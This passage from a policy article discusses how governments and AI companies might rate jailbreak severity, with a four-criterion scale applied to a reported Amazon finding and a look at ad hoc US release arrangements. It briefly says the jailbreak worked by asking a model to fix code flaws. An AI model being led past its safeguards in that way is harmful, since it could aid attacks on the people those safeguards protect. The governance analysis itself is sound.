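Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided it does so through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. After the order, the company began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft in Anthropic's account has four criteria. Amazon's finding might score as follows, if Anthropic's description of it is accurate:

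| Criterion | Question | Possible score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take the user beyond existing tools? | Low: weaker models gave the same help |
| Breadth | How many kinds of attack does it help with? | Low: it unlocked one kind of behaviour |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little work does it take to turn it into an attack? | Uncertain: the prompts were simple, but finding a flaw is only one step |
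| Discoverability | How easily could others find it? | Fairly high: it mostly involved asking the model to fix flaws in code |

The result depends on how much each criterion counts, since two scores are low, one is fairly high and one is uncertain. If a jailbreak offers no capability gain, it hardly matters how easy it is to find, so adding up the four scores would exaggerate the danger. The companies drafting the scale also sell the models it would apply to, and would benefit from a high threshold. Governments could rely on the companies for technical knowledge but have independent experts set the weights.

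Meanwhile, the US government has been making decisions model by model. Mayer Brown reports that on 26 June another developer released new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request. The developer called this a short-term step while it worked with officials on a repeatable process. Axios describes the arrangements as ad hoc and reports that OpenAI considered government reviews of its model unsustainable.

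Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could instead publish the technical limits at which its controls apply. It would have to update them often, because the capability gained from a jailbreak depends on what other models can already do. A jailbreak that deserved an emergency response in June might add nothing by December, once a weaker model offered the same help without being jailbroken.
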